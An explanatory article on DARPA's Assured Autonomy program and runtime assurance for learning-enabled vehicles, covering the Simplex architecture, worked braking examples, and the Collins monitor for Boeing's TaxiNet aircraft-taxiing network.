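# DARPA's Assured Autonomy Program and Runtime Monitors for Learning-Enabled Military Systems

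## What DARPA asked for and how a runtime monitor works

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in August 2017, and it was scheduled to run until April 2022. It concerned vehicles that steer, brake or dive partly on the output of machine-learned software, such as unmanned aircraft, driverless ground vehicles and robot submarines. These vehicles are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The learned part, such as a neural network that reads camera images, is called a learning-enabled component. Its behavior comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer.

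One of the program's main products was the runtime monitor, software that checks a system during operation and signals when a stated condition fails. Because a signal alone doesn't prevent harm, engineers usually pair the monitor with a simpler, verified backup controller or maneuver that takes over when the monitor intervenes. The combination of untrusted controller, monitor and trusted response is called runtime assurance. Its advantage is that the vehicle's safety no longer depends on the learned component working correctly.

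### Why testing and certification break down

Sandeep Neema, DARPA's manager for the program, illustrated the problem by comparing two car braking systems in *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a set of briefing slides for prospective bidders. In manual brake-by-wire, the driver presses a pedal and electronics pass the request to the brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for this system. According to Neema, nobody could do so for the second system, which brakes by itself to avoid a collision, using a camera, a trained neural network that interprets the picture, and a controller that learns how the car responds.

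Aviation has the strictest written rules for showing that software can be trusted. American, European and Canadian authorities use a document called DO-178C to approve commercial aerospace software. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains that it sets out development and verification work for software levels from A (most critical) to E (least critical). *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarizes its principle as requiring every line of code to trace to a requirement and every requirement to trace to some code.

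This works well for the brake pedal. A requirement might state that at half pedal travel the program commands half the braking pressure within 50 milliseconds, and an engineer can point to the lines of code that do this. Testers write test cases from the requirements, run them, and check a coverage report, which lists any code the tests never reached. That code either lacks a test or shouldn't be there. Developers do all this because they have to show that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else", as Cofer (2020) writes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Darren Cofer is an engineer at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that had a team in the program.

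The same procedure doesn't work on the network, because no line of code corresponds to the requirement "brake for a pedestrian". The program consists of a few routines that multiply and add, and everything that distinguishes a pedestrian from a mailbox is in a large table of numbers that training produced. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. A single photograph of an empty road runs practically all of the code, but the testers still don't know whether the network recognizes pedestrians. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers typically train such networks on labeled examples without any formal requirements, and that the resulting network may have millions of parameters and react to small changes in its surroundings.

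European regulators faced the same problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can learn from aviation, quotes a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean that calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats trained networks in general as breaking the assumption that the same input gives the same output. That seems too strong for a network that reads camera images, which will normally return the same answer for the same picture once its weights are fixed. The problem is that no document specifies enough for anyone to work out beforehand what that answer should be.

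Even if nobody can trace a vehicle's network, enough driving might show whether the vehicle is safe. When DARPA (2017) announced the program, it discussed this idea as "equivalent levels of safety", which means running the autonomous vehicle in physical trials until its accident rate emerges and comparing that with the known rate for human drivers. Neema's slides cite a 2016 RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars for what this would require: 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. That comes to 22 million miles a year, roughly what a hundred cars would cover driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it offered very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences, which matter most here.

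Developers usually evaluate a machine learning system by its accuracy on test images held back from training. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that this figure can inspire overconfidence because it assumes that most future data will resemble past data. A military vehicle in contested territory will probably encounter many out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Engineers try to limit this exposure by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work (daylight, dry pavement, speeds under some limit), but conditions can still move outside that domain during operation, such as when it starts to rain.

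Even inside that domain, a network that misreads one image in ten thousand will, at ten images a second, misread one about every 17 minutes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, gives commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as a probability of one in a billion, which it relates to flight hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one misread image need not cause an accident, but no plausible improvement in test accuracy would close a gap of that size. The abstract of Cofer's 2020 HCSS talk, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, concludes that current methods essentially rule learned components out of safety-critical aerospace uses.

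### The program

DARPA wanted what it called continual assurance. According to the program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, developers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct function at design time, and monitoring and re-evaluation then keep that assurance up to date in operation as the system and its environment change. Neema told the press that older practice assumed that systems "once deployed, do not learn and evolve".

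The word "provisionally" matters in the definition because the evidence that a learned system is safe may hold only under certain conditions. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For ordinary software, the evidence comes from tests and proofs and remains valid. For learned software, Neema's diagrams replace much of it with "conditional evidence". Suppose tests show that a braking network reliably finds pedestrians in daylight on dry roads. That result supports the claim that the car stops for pedestrians, but only while those conditions hold. The onboard monitor has to check that they do.

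DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Design for Assurance covered tools for use before deployment: formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the system has some property), simulation designed to provoke unexpected behavior, and methods for generating monitors automatically from a design. Assurance Monitoring and Control covered the monitors themselves. DARPA asked teams in that area for software that enforces hard safety limits, software that detects when operating conditions have drifted from those in the training data, and learning algorithms that satisfy safety constraints during training.

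Dynamic Assurance covered the overall assurance argument. Its teams were to build dynamic assurance cases, in which software re-evaluates the evidence and confidence while the vehicle operates. Integration and Experimentation Platforms supplied the vehicles and the challenge problems, which were sets of tasks on which the other teams would try their tools. A company that won a platform award could not also win one for tools, so no company would set the tests for its own tools. DARPA also required the platforms to be unclassified, which probably explains why so much of the work was published openly.

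The schedule had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, and Neema's chart runs from May 2018 to April 2022. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) describes the sequence as initial research and tool development, then enhancement, then maturation and demonstration on the vehicles. Neema attached target figures to each phase:

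| Measure | Then current | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design-time tools can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
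| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 times | 0.01 times | 0.001 times |

The dimensions are the quantities needed to describe the system's state, such as position, speed and heading. Overhead is the extra computing that monitoring requires, relative to the vehicle's normal use of its resources. At 50%, a monitor would need half as much computing as the rest of the system, a heavy demand on a small vehicle. The figures for trials are the most ambitious in the table, since a thousandfold cut would reduce 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials to between 10 and 100.

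These measures were examples, not contract terms. Neema headed the slide "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose their own similar quantitative measures. DARPA did insist that the scale and complexity of the problems increase by an order of magnitude across the phases.

The example platform in the briefing was notional too. Neema sketched an autonomous surface ship that would learn to recognize other vessels, obey the collision regulations at sea (COLREGs), and eventually trail a ship that was trying to get away. The plan kept the first two phases in simulation and left physical trials, on a stand-in vessel, to the third. No surface ship appears among the platforms the teams later used. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams had by the end of Phase 1 worked with a small Boeing test aircraft, a Northrop Grumman underwater vehicle,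 and a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle provided by the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. Inside Defense reported from an interview with Neema that Boeing's testbeds included a modified Cessna. The aircraft and the Army vehicle had both carried out physical demonstrations by the end of Phase 1, earlier than the notional plan had foreseen. Neema cautioned that important work remained before the technology would be eligible for real-world deployment.

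### The Simplex arrangement

Runtime assurance predates the program and goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, according to Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*. Barron, an engineering firm, later extended the approach with Air Force funding. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), published after the program's scheduled end, still describes this kind of monitoring with a fallback as a common architecture for learning-enabled controllers.

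Sha's slogan for the idea is "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. In the example, a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that somebody has proved correct. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A single pass then checks whether the resulting list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program runs instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha remarks that the guarantee would hold even if a human did the sorting.

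Vehicles are harder, because often no one can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's way around this is to ask a weaker question: would the vehicle still be in a state from which the simple controller could save it? If so, the command may go ahead even though its merits remain unknown. One cycle of the resulting loop, many of which may run in a second, goes like this:

1. Sensors report the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed.
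2. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that this command would produce one time step later.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup controller, starting from that predicted state, could still keep the vehicle within its safety limits.
5. If the backup could, the switch passes the command to the motors and brakes unchanged. If it could not, the switch throws the command away and sends the backup controller's command.

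The method depends on step 4 and on the distinction between two sets of states. The allowed states are those that break no safety rule at this moment. The recoverable states are the allowed states from which the backup controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because braking can't prevent the crash. Waiting until a rule is broken would therefore be too late, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller while the state is still recoverable.

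The proof uses that condition and assumes that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the switch accepts a command, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just checked it. If the switch rejects a command, the backup controller acts, and by the definition of recoverable states it moves the vehicle to another recoverable state. Every state is therefore recoverable, and since all recoverable states are allowed, the vehicle never breaks a rule. The proof does not depend on what is inside the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

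The safety guarantee depends on several assumptions, however. The model in step 3 has to match the real vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model lapses when the vehicle departs from it significantly. The sensor readings in step 1 have to be correct. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, which must also always run on time. A neural network can defeat the design without issuing a bad command if it uses so much processor time that the backup controller runs late.

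Engineers can determine whether a state is recoverable in two ways. The first is to compute the whole recoverable set in advance and store it. This makes the check quick, but the computation becomes intractable for complicated vehicles, and simplified versions of the set tend to be so cautious that the backup takes over needlessly. The second is to have the monitor simulate the backup maneuver in every cycle, from the predicted state to a safe resting place. This copes better with a changing environment but takes more computing, and its forecasts get less reliable the longer the maneuver lasts. A truck can end the maneuver by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a loiter circle, a loop that the aircraft can fly repeatedly without hitting anything.

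If the switch returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger passes, that controller may push straight back to the limit, and the vehicle jerks between the two controllers. Some designs therefore latch, meaning the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a human operator's approval. Others replace the switch with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe.

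The Boeing 777 shows how a backup controller limits the main one. Sha describes its flight software as a sophisticated normal controller backed by a secondary one, which is based on 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. For the backup to be useful, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle, even if the normal controller could handle more. A weak backup controller therefore restricts what a vehicle can do, however good its neural network is.

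### Braking before a line

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any vehicle in the program. A driverless truck is traveling at 10 meters per second toward a line it must not cross. Its backup controller only brakes, at 5 meters per second squared. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 100/10, or 10 meters. A state is recoverable if the truck is at least its stopping distance from the line. The monitor runs every 0.2 seconds, during which the truck covers 2 meters.

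The monitor's decision depends on the proposed command as well as the truck's position. When the truck is 13 meters from the line and the neural network proposes holding its speed, the monitor predicts that 11 meters will remain at the next check. The truck would need 10 meters to stop, so the monitor passes the command. If the network had instead proposed accelerating at 3 meters per second squared, the truck would have had 10.9 meters left at the next check and been moving at 10.6 meters per second. It would have needed 11.2 meters to stop at that speed, so the monitor would have rejected the command.

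At 11 meters from the line, the network again outputs a command to hold the speed. Following it would leave the truck a predicted 9 meters from the line, but the truck needs 10 meters to stop. The switch discards the command, the brakes come on immediately, and the truck stops 1 meter short of the line.

A different monitor might look only at the present state and intervene once the remaining distance is less than the stopping distance. At 11 meters, it raises no alarm. At the next check the truck is at 9 meters, the alarm goes off, and the truck crosses the line at about 3 meters per second despite full braking. The truck had broken no rule before crossing, and the alarm was accurate, but it came one step too late for the backup controller to stop the truck before the line.

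The sound design also fails if its model is wrong. On a wet surface that allows only 4 meters per second squared of braking, the truck needs 12.5 meters to stop, so starting to brake at 11 meters is too late. A monitor with a buffer, such as one that always assumed wet roads, would have started braking in time, but on dry roads it would stop the truck earlier than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between missed detections, when the monitor overlooks real danger, and false alarms, when it intervenes unnecessarily, and the right balance depends on the machine. Elevator doors should almost never miss a person, but they can occasionally reopen needlessly because passengers can take the stairs. A military vehicle that stops whenever its monitor is uncertain may satisfy its safety rule but never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous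 Driving* criticizes earlier work for concentrating on collisions and road boundaries without addressing whether the vehicle could still finish its task.

### Where a monitor can look

The truck's monitor measured position and speed and used no data from the neural network. Cofer lists four things a monitor can check: the learned component's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, and, as with the truck, the state of the vehicle.

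An input monitor examines the camera image. It can flag fog, a blocked lens, or a kind of scene on which the network is known to do badly before a wrong answer affects the vehicle. Some input monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new input is by comparing it with a held-out calibration set. These monitors can raise a false alarm when the network handles an unusual image correctly, and they can miss an error when it misreads an ordinary one.

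A monitor can record which artificial neurons in the network respond to an image and how strongly. Cofer proposes looking for activation patterns associated with poor performance, low confidence or "surprise". This can reveal a problem even when the image looks normal from outside the network. The method requires access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not grant, and engineers have to learn from data which patterns are linked to errors. The monitor misses a confident mistake if the activations look ordinary.

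Output monitors don't need such access. They test whether the component's outputs stay within stated bounds and agree with one another. A few lines of conventional code can detect a fault that makes the reported distance to an obstacle jump by 40 meters in a tenth of a second. Output monitors miss steady, plausible errors, such as a network placing the edge of the road one meter too far to the left in every image. Detecting that kind of error requires an independent measurement of the same quantity.

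A monitor of the vehicle's state tests the safety rule directly. Cofer's examples are a geofence (a boundary on the map), the limits of safe flight, and an aircraft's position on the runway, which engineers often express as cross-track error, the sideways distance between a vehicle and the line it should follow. The monitor works the same way whatever the cause of the danger, because a bad network, a bad training set and a gust of wind all show up as drift toward a limit. But it can detect the drift only after it begins, which leaves less time to react than a warning from a monitor that checks the inputs. It can also enforce only limits on quantities that trusted sensors can measure.

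Only the vehicle's state can settle the question in step 4 of the Simplex loop. An alarm from an input monitor is a reason to distrust the network, but it doesn't show whether the truck can still stop. A designer who relies on that alarm alone has to show separately that the backup controller can recover from whatever state the vehicle is in when the alarm comes. It therefore makes sense to combine the monitor placements, so that early warnings give the system more time to respond and the vehicle-state check enforces the limit.

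In the slides, Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backup controllers that are easier to verify than the learned component, a doubt that applies to the whole approach. They clearly can for a line at a known position, since the monitor needs only a position, a speed and one formula. It is much less clear that they can for a pedestrian. The car uses a neural network because nobody knows how to write a short, verifiable program that recognizes people in camera images, and a monitor that also has to recognize them has the same problem. A range sensor partly avoids this because detecting any solid object ahead is easier than recognizing a person, but the car will then also brake for an empty cardboard box.

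## Aircraft taxiing: checking a neural network against simpler sensors

For taxiing, engineers can find a check that looks simpler than the neural network. An aircraft on the ground follows a painted centerline. A runway database gives the line's position, and ordinary navigation instruments can estimate the aircraft's distance from it without interpreting images. Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, uses a neural network to make this estimate from camera images. Collins Aerospace then built a runtime monitor around TaxiNet with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. Cofer, who led the Collins team, calls Boeing's platform Deep Taxi on the project's web page.

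### How TaxiNet steers

A forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing sends images to the network. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway. A hand-coded controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. As the aircraft moves, the camera takes another image and the cycle repeats. According to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), the network takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

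Much of the published work on TaxiNet took place in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, with a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 meters per second. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a simple controller for this setup:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated cross-track error in meters, θ is the estimated heading error in degrees, and φ is the steering angle in degrees. If positive numbers mean "to the right", an aircraft 2 meters right of the line and pointing straight down the runway steers about 1.5 degrees to the left.

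Under this formula, if the network always places the aircraft 3 meters to the left of its true position, the controller steers right until the estimate is zero. The aircraft then travels 3 meters to the right of the centerline. The steering loop cannot detect the error because it has no other source of position data.

Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, at least in the version it gave to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Asaadi and colleagues used a limit of 2 meters, which their industrial partner got from professional pilots. They treat this limit as a reliability requirement, separate from the safety requirement that the aircraft not run off the side of the pavement. An aircraft 3 meters from the centerline of a wide runway has exceeded the reliability limit but hasn't yet endangered anyone. Collins based its design on the same distinction.

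### What went wrong in the simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues from Berkeley and Boeing measured how often the network met its requirement. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction. To pass, it had to get within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

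The starting positions were difficult, but the controller could handle them. When the team reran the failed cases with the simulator's true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time, so all the failures came from the network.

Some failures had obvious causes. The network consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, and it steered the aircraft off the runway near a crossing with another runway, where the markings were obscured. Its performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, since it fluctuated from hour to hour even though the pictures were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

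Retraining on more varied images raised the pass rate considerably, to between 82% and 86% depending on how the team chose the images, and the best version left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But when the team added images of the runway crossing, a known weakness, to one training set and continued training, the pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues conclude that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment.

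Researchers kept using TaxiNet as a test problem after the program's scheduled end. *SAVER* (2024) started a simulated aircraft 5 meters from the centerline and 10 degrees off heading, with noise added to the camera images. After 100 meters of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 meter of the centerline 90% of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) simulated the task with a small wheeled robot instead of an aircraft.

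### Three estimates and a rule for choosing

Collins took a different approach from Berkeley's, letting the network steer despite its flaws and adding conventional software that estimates the cross-track error in three other ways. The monitor uses these estimates to check the aircraft's position without checking the network's own estimate, so network errors that don't push the aircraft toward the edge cause no alarm.

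Cofer describes the estimate from satellite positioning (GPS) as the preferred one. The software adds up the GPS receiver's velocity readings over time to calculate how far the aircraft has moved sideways from a known starting point. Collins probably chose velocity because an ordinary GPS position can be wrong by several meters, which is more than the tracking allowance, while GPS velocity is usually much more precise. Small errors still accumulate, so if the sideways velocity is wrong by 2 centimeters per second, the position estimate is wrong by 1.2 meters after a minute.

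Classical computer vision can correct that drift. It searches the camera image for the edges and pattern of the painted centerline, using rules written by a programmer rather than learned from examples. With the camera's calibration, the software can convert the line's position in the image into a distance in meters. Collins uses this distance to reset the GPS estimate, and uses it directly if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.

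If neither is available, the design falls back on the inertial reference system, which measures acceleration. The software starts from the best recent estimate and adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then velocity to get position. This needs no outside signal, but it can cover only short gaps because a constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An illustrative error of 0.01 meters per second squared puts the estimate off by half a meter after 10 seconds, 2 meters after 20 seconds and 18 meters after a minute.

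A component called the monitor selector applies this rule continually. Cofer presents the variety of sensors as a way to maximize availability, so that the aircraft nearly always has a usable estimate and doesn't have to stop whenever one sensor drops out. The selector picks one estimate rather than taking a vote, so if an adversary broadcast false GPS signals and the receiver still reported a small error, the selector would keep using GPS even when the other two estimates agreed with each other and contradicted GPS. Resets from the computer vision software would limit the damage, but only while the centerline was visible.

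The three estimates are also less independent than they appear. Cofer's diagram shows one camera, which presumably serves both the neural network and the computer vision software, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Computer vision also resets the GPS estimate, and either of them can supply the inertial system's starting point, so one misreading of the painted line could spread to all three estimates.

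### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

The selected estimate goes to the contingency manager, which decides whether to intervene and also has access to braking profiles and the runway database. The manager issues one of three commands: NORMAL leaves the network responsible for the aircraft's performance, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft.

The decision depends on the aircraft's current position and on where it is predicted to stop if it starts braking now. This is the Simplex recoverability test, with the brakes as the backup controller.

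The following example uses invented limits and braking figures. An aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second and must stay within 8 meters of the centerline. A bad estimate from the network has caused it to turn right, with a heading error of about 11.5 degrees, so it moves 1 meter sideways for every 5 meters it rolls. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the aircraft by 1 meter per second every second. It would roll 2.5 meters during the delay and 12.5 meters while braking, drifting 3 meters sideways over the full 15 meters. The contingency manager adds half a meter because the GPS estimate is uncertain. It commands SLOW when the worst-case stopping point reaches 6.5 meters from the centerline and HALT when it reaches 7.5 meters.

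| Time | Speed | Distance from centerline | Worst-case stop | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m/s | 2.0 m | 5.5 m | NORMAL |
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 3.0 m | 6.5 m | SLOW |
| 4.5 s | 2 m/s | 5.6 m | 6.7 m | SLOW |
| 6.5 s | 2 m/s | 6.4 m | 7.5 m | HALT |
| 9 s | 0 m/s | 7.0 m | 7.5 m | HALT |

At 2 meters per second, the aircraft needs only 3 meters to stop and drifts 0.6 meters as it does. The worst-case stopping point therefore barely moves during the slowdown, although the aircraft itself gets closer to the edge. After the SLOW command, the aircraft takes five and a half seconds to reach the HALT threshold, instead of the one second it would have taken at its original speed. In that time it may pass the shadow or worn paint that confused the network, and the network can steer back to the line.

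Cofer gives this as one reason for having a SLOW command. Another is that the monitor's uncertainty may shrink in the extra time, for instance when the computer vision software finds the centerline again. If the uncertainty in the example were 2 meters instead of half a meter, the monitor would issue SLOW when the aircraft was only 1.5 meters off the line, a deviation Boeing's requirement still allowed. Poor sensors make this kind of monitor interrupt aircraft that are taxiing acceptably.

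Those interruptions matter because an aircraft stopped on a runway may block another. Cofer lists minimizing unnecessary stops among the aircraft's safety requirements, along with staying on the runway or taxiway.

Collins used a separate confidence monitor to determine when the network may resume after an intervention. It checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data. This monitor allows recovery from a temporary SLOW or HALT, but it plays no part in the rule for choosing a position estimate. The arrangement seems sensible because software that judges whether an image is familiar is hard to verify, and here its mistakes don't remove the protection against leaving the runway. If it wrongly approves an image, the network resumes steering, the aircraft drifts again, and the position monitors intervene again, while a wrong rejection makes the aircraft wait longer than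 necessary.

### What the proofs cover

Collins applied its strongest methods to the monitor selector and the contingency manager, whose decisions determine whether the aircraft stops. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that the result is correct, instead of having a programmer write them and then testing them. A formal specification states in logic what a program must do, such as "if GPS is available and its error is no larger than that of computer vision, output the GPS estimate". Synthesis software then derives a program that satisfies the specification, which removes a whole class of programming mistakes from these components.

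The proof doesn't show that the specification is right, so if the specification has the wrong stopping distance, the program will too. The proof also doesn't cover the accuracy of the position estimates. Cofer describes the algorithms that produce them as "traditional verified (or verifiable)", so some may not have been verified yet.

The team also modeled the system in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of embedded systems, and gave its components contracts that state what each assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, the GPS software might guarantee a new estimate every second with an error below half a meter, while the contingency manager might guarantee a timely HALT assuming it receives ten estimates a second. The aircraft could then leave the runway even if both components met their contracts. A tool called AGREE checks the contracts against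 one another and would find this mismatch before anyone built the system.

The contracts don't have to guarantee that the network is accurate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later study of TaxiNet, assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and works out what the rest of the system needs to remain safe.

Collins also produced an assurance case with the tool Resolute, which ties the argument to the architecture model. The argument for the taxiing system relies on the runtime assurance architecture, the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and contingency manager, and the contingency actions that limit unnecessary stopping. Because the argument refers to components in the model, engineers can automatically check whether it still matches the design after a change. For example, if someone removes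 the inertial monitor, a claim that depends on three monitors should no longer hold. Collins could export the case to AdvoCATE, an assurance-case tool from another team in the program.

DARPA (2020) described the work by Collins, Berkeley and a third team, SGT, as capable of "provably enhancing system safety" during ground operations. In Collins's case, the proof covers the monitor's logic. Keeping the aircraft on the runway also depends on the brakes, sensors and runway paint, which engineers have to check by measurement.

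### Tests with badly trained networks

To test the monitor, Collins needed a network that would reliably make errors. The team trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Berkeley's findings suggest that both fail because of the aircraft's shadow. The shadow never appears in the morning training images. It appears in nearly all the afternoon images taken under clear skies, but is missing at noon.

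Cofer shows the morning-trained network with and without the monitor. The network's errors led to unsafe behavior when the monitor was absent, but when it was present, the contingency manager intervened and the aircraft remained safe. The monitor also kept the aircraft safe in the run with the afternoon-trained network, issuing SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the team's conference paper on the demonstration, concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component.

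These tests show that the parts work together, but they give little evidence of how well. Cofer's slides give the times of day and the outcomes, but not the number of runs, the distances from the centerline or how often the monitor intervened. The most important missing figure is how often the monitor slowed or stopped an aircraft that a good network was steering properly. A monitor that always commands HALT would also have passed both tests. Berkeley's study is much stronger in this respect because it reports failure rates over thousands of runs, but it measured the network without a monitor. Running the same 4,000 cases with the Collins monitor switched on would have shown how many of the runway departures it prevented and how many good runs it interrupted.

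The tests also involved faults that this monitor is well suited to detect. A badly trained network makes the aircraft drift, and all three estimates measure drift. None of them would detect a baggage cart on the centerline. Other teams in the program worked on monitors for obstacles and for bad camera images.

### Is the monitor really easier to verify?

Cofer objects that monitors and backups may be no easier to verify than the network. This objection applies more to some parts of the taxiing design than to others.

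The inertial and GPS estimates pass easily. Each consists of a few formulas, and engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement and have long experience with the sensors' errors. The backup is also simple, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

Boeing's neural network had more than two million parameters and was far too large for verification tools to handle directly. To get a version small enough to analyze, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shrank the images to 8 by 16 pixels and trained a network with only 32 artificial neurons in its hidden layers.

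Conventional computer vision is a more doubtful check than the other options. Its code is readable, and an engineer can explain why it marked a particular edge, which nobody can do for the network. But a requirement such as "find the centerline" is as hard to make precise for an edge detector as for a neural network. Worn paint, glare and the crossing where TaxiNet failed could all cause the software to fail. Ideally it would report that it had found no line, and the selector would use something else. But it might instead detect the wrong line and report a wrong result with high confidence. Engineers would have to test for this on large numbers of images, and the monitor was supposed to make that kind of testing unnecessary.

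The objection is therefore partly valid, but it applies mostly to the part of the monitor that relies on the camera. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) makes a similar distinction among learned components. Cofer calls perception a strength of neural networks but also the hardest use to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are unclear. The slides recommend starting with functions whose failure has minor consequences, or with small networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input. Cofer still lists runtime assurance as a useful tool, so three years of further work had not made it redundant for vision.

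### Why use the network at all?

The designers keep Boeing's neural network, even though GPS, computer vision and inertial sensing can also locate the centerline, because performance requires more accuracy than safety does. Cofer assigns accuracy, performance and efficiency to the learned component, and requires the monitors only to keep the aircraft within its safety limits. The monitors can therefore be imprecise, as long as engineers know how large their errors can be. On a runway 30 meters wide, an estimate that is wrong by 2 meters is good enough to keep the aircraft on the pavement, but not to keep it within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

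The arrangement also makes the network easier to change. Collins based its architecture on F3269-17, an ASTM International standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. According to Cofer, the aim was a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the vehicle each time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this standard and its 2021 successor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The paper considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of the neural networks themselves.

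The argument about performance is weaker for taxiing than it sounds. Cofer rates the GPS estimate as high-performance, and with regular resets from computer vision it might well track the line closely enough to steer by. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes TaxiNet as a research prototype for assessing whether learned components are applicable in safety-critical settings. This research purpose justifies the network better than any need for it in taxiing. Boeing did pursue the application further. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports later demonstrations of automated taxiing in a project with the European regulator.

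A camera-based network would be most useful to a military operator where an enemy is jamming GPS. There the Collins monitor would lose its preferred estimate and depend on computer vision, which needs a visible line and probably uses the same camera as the network. If the line also disappeared, only inertial sensing would remain. With the acceleration error used earlier, the inertial estimate would be off by 2 meters after 20 seconds, the time it takes to taxi 100 meters at 5 meters per second. The contingency manager would soon have to stop the aircraft, even if the network was still steering it correctly.

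## Aircraft taxiing: obstacles, bad camera images and unfamiliar conditions

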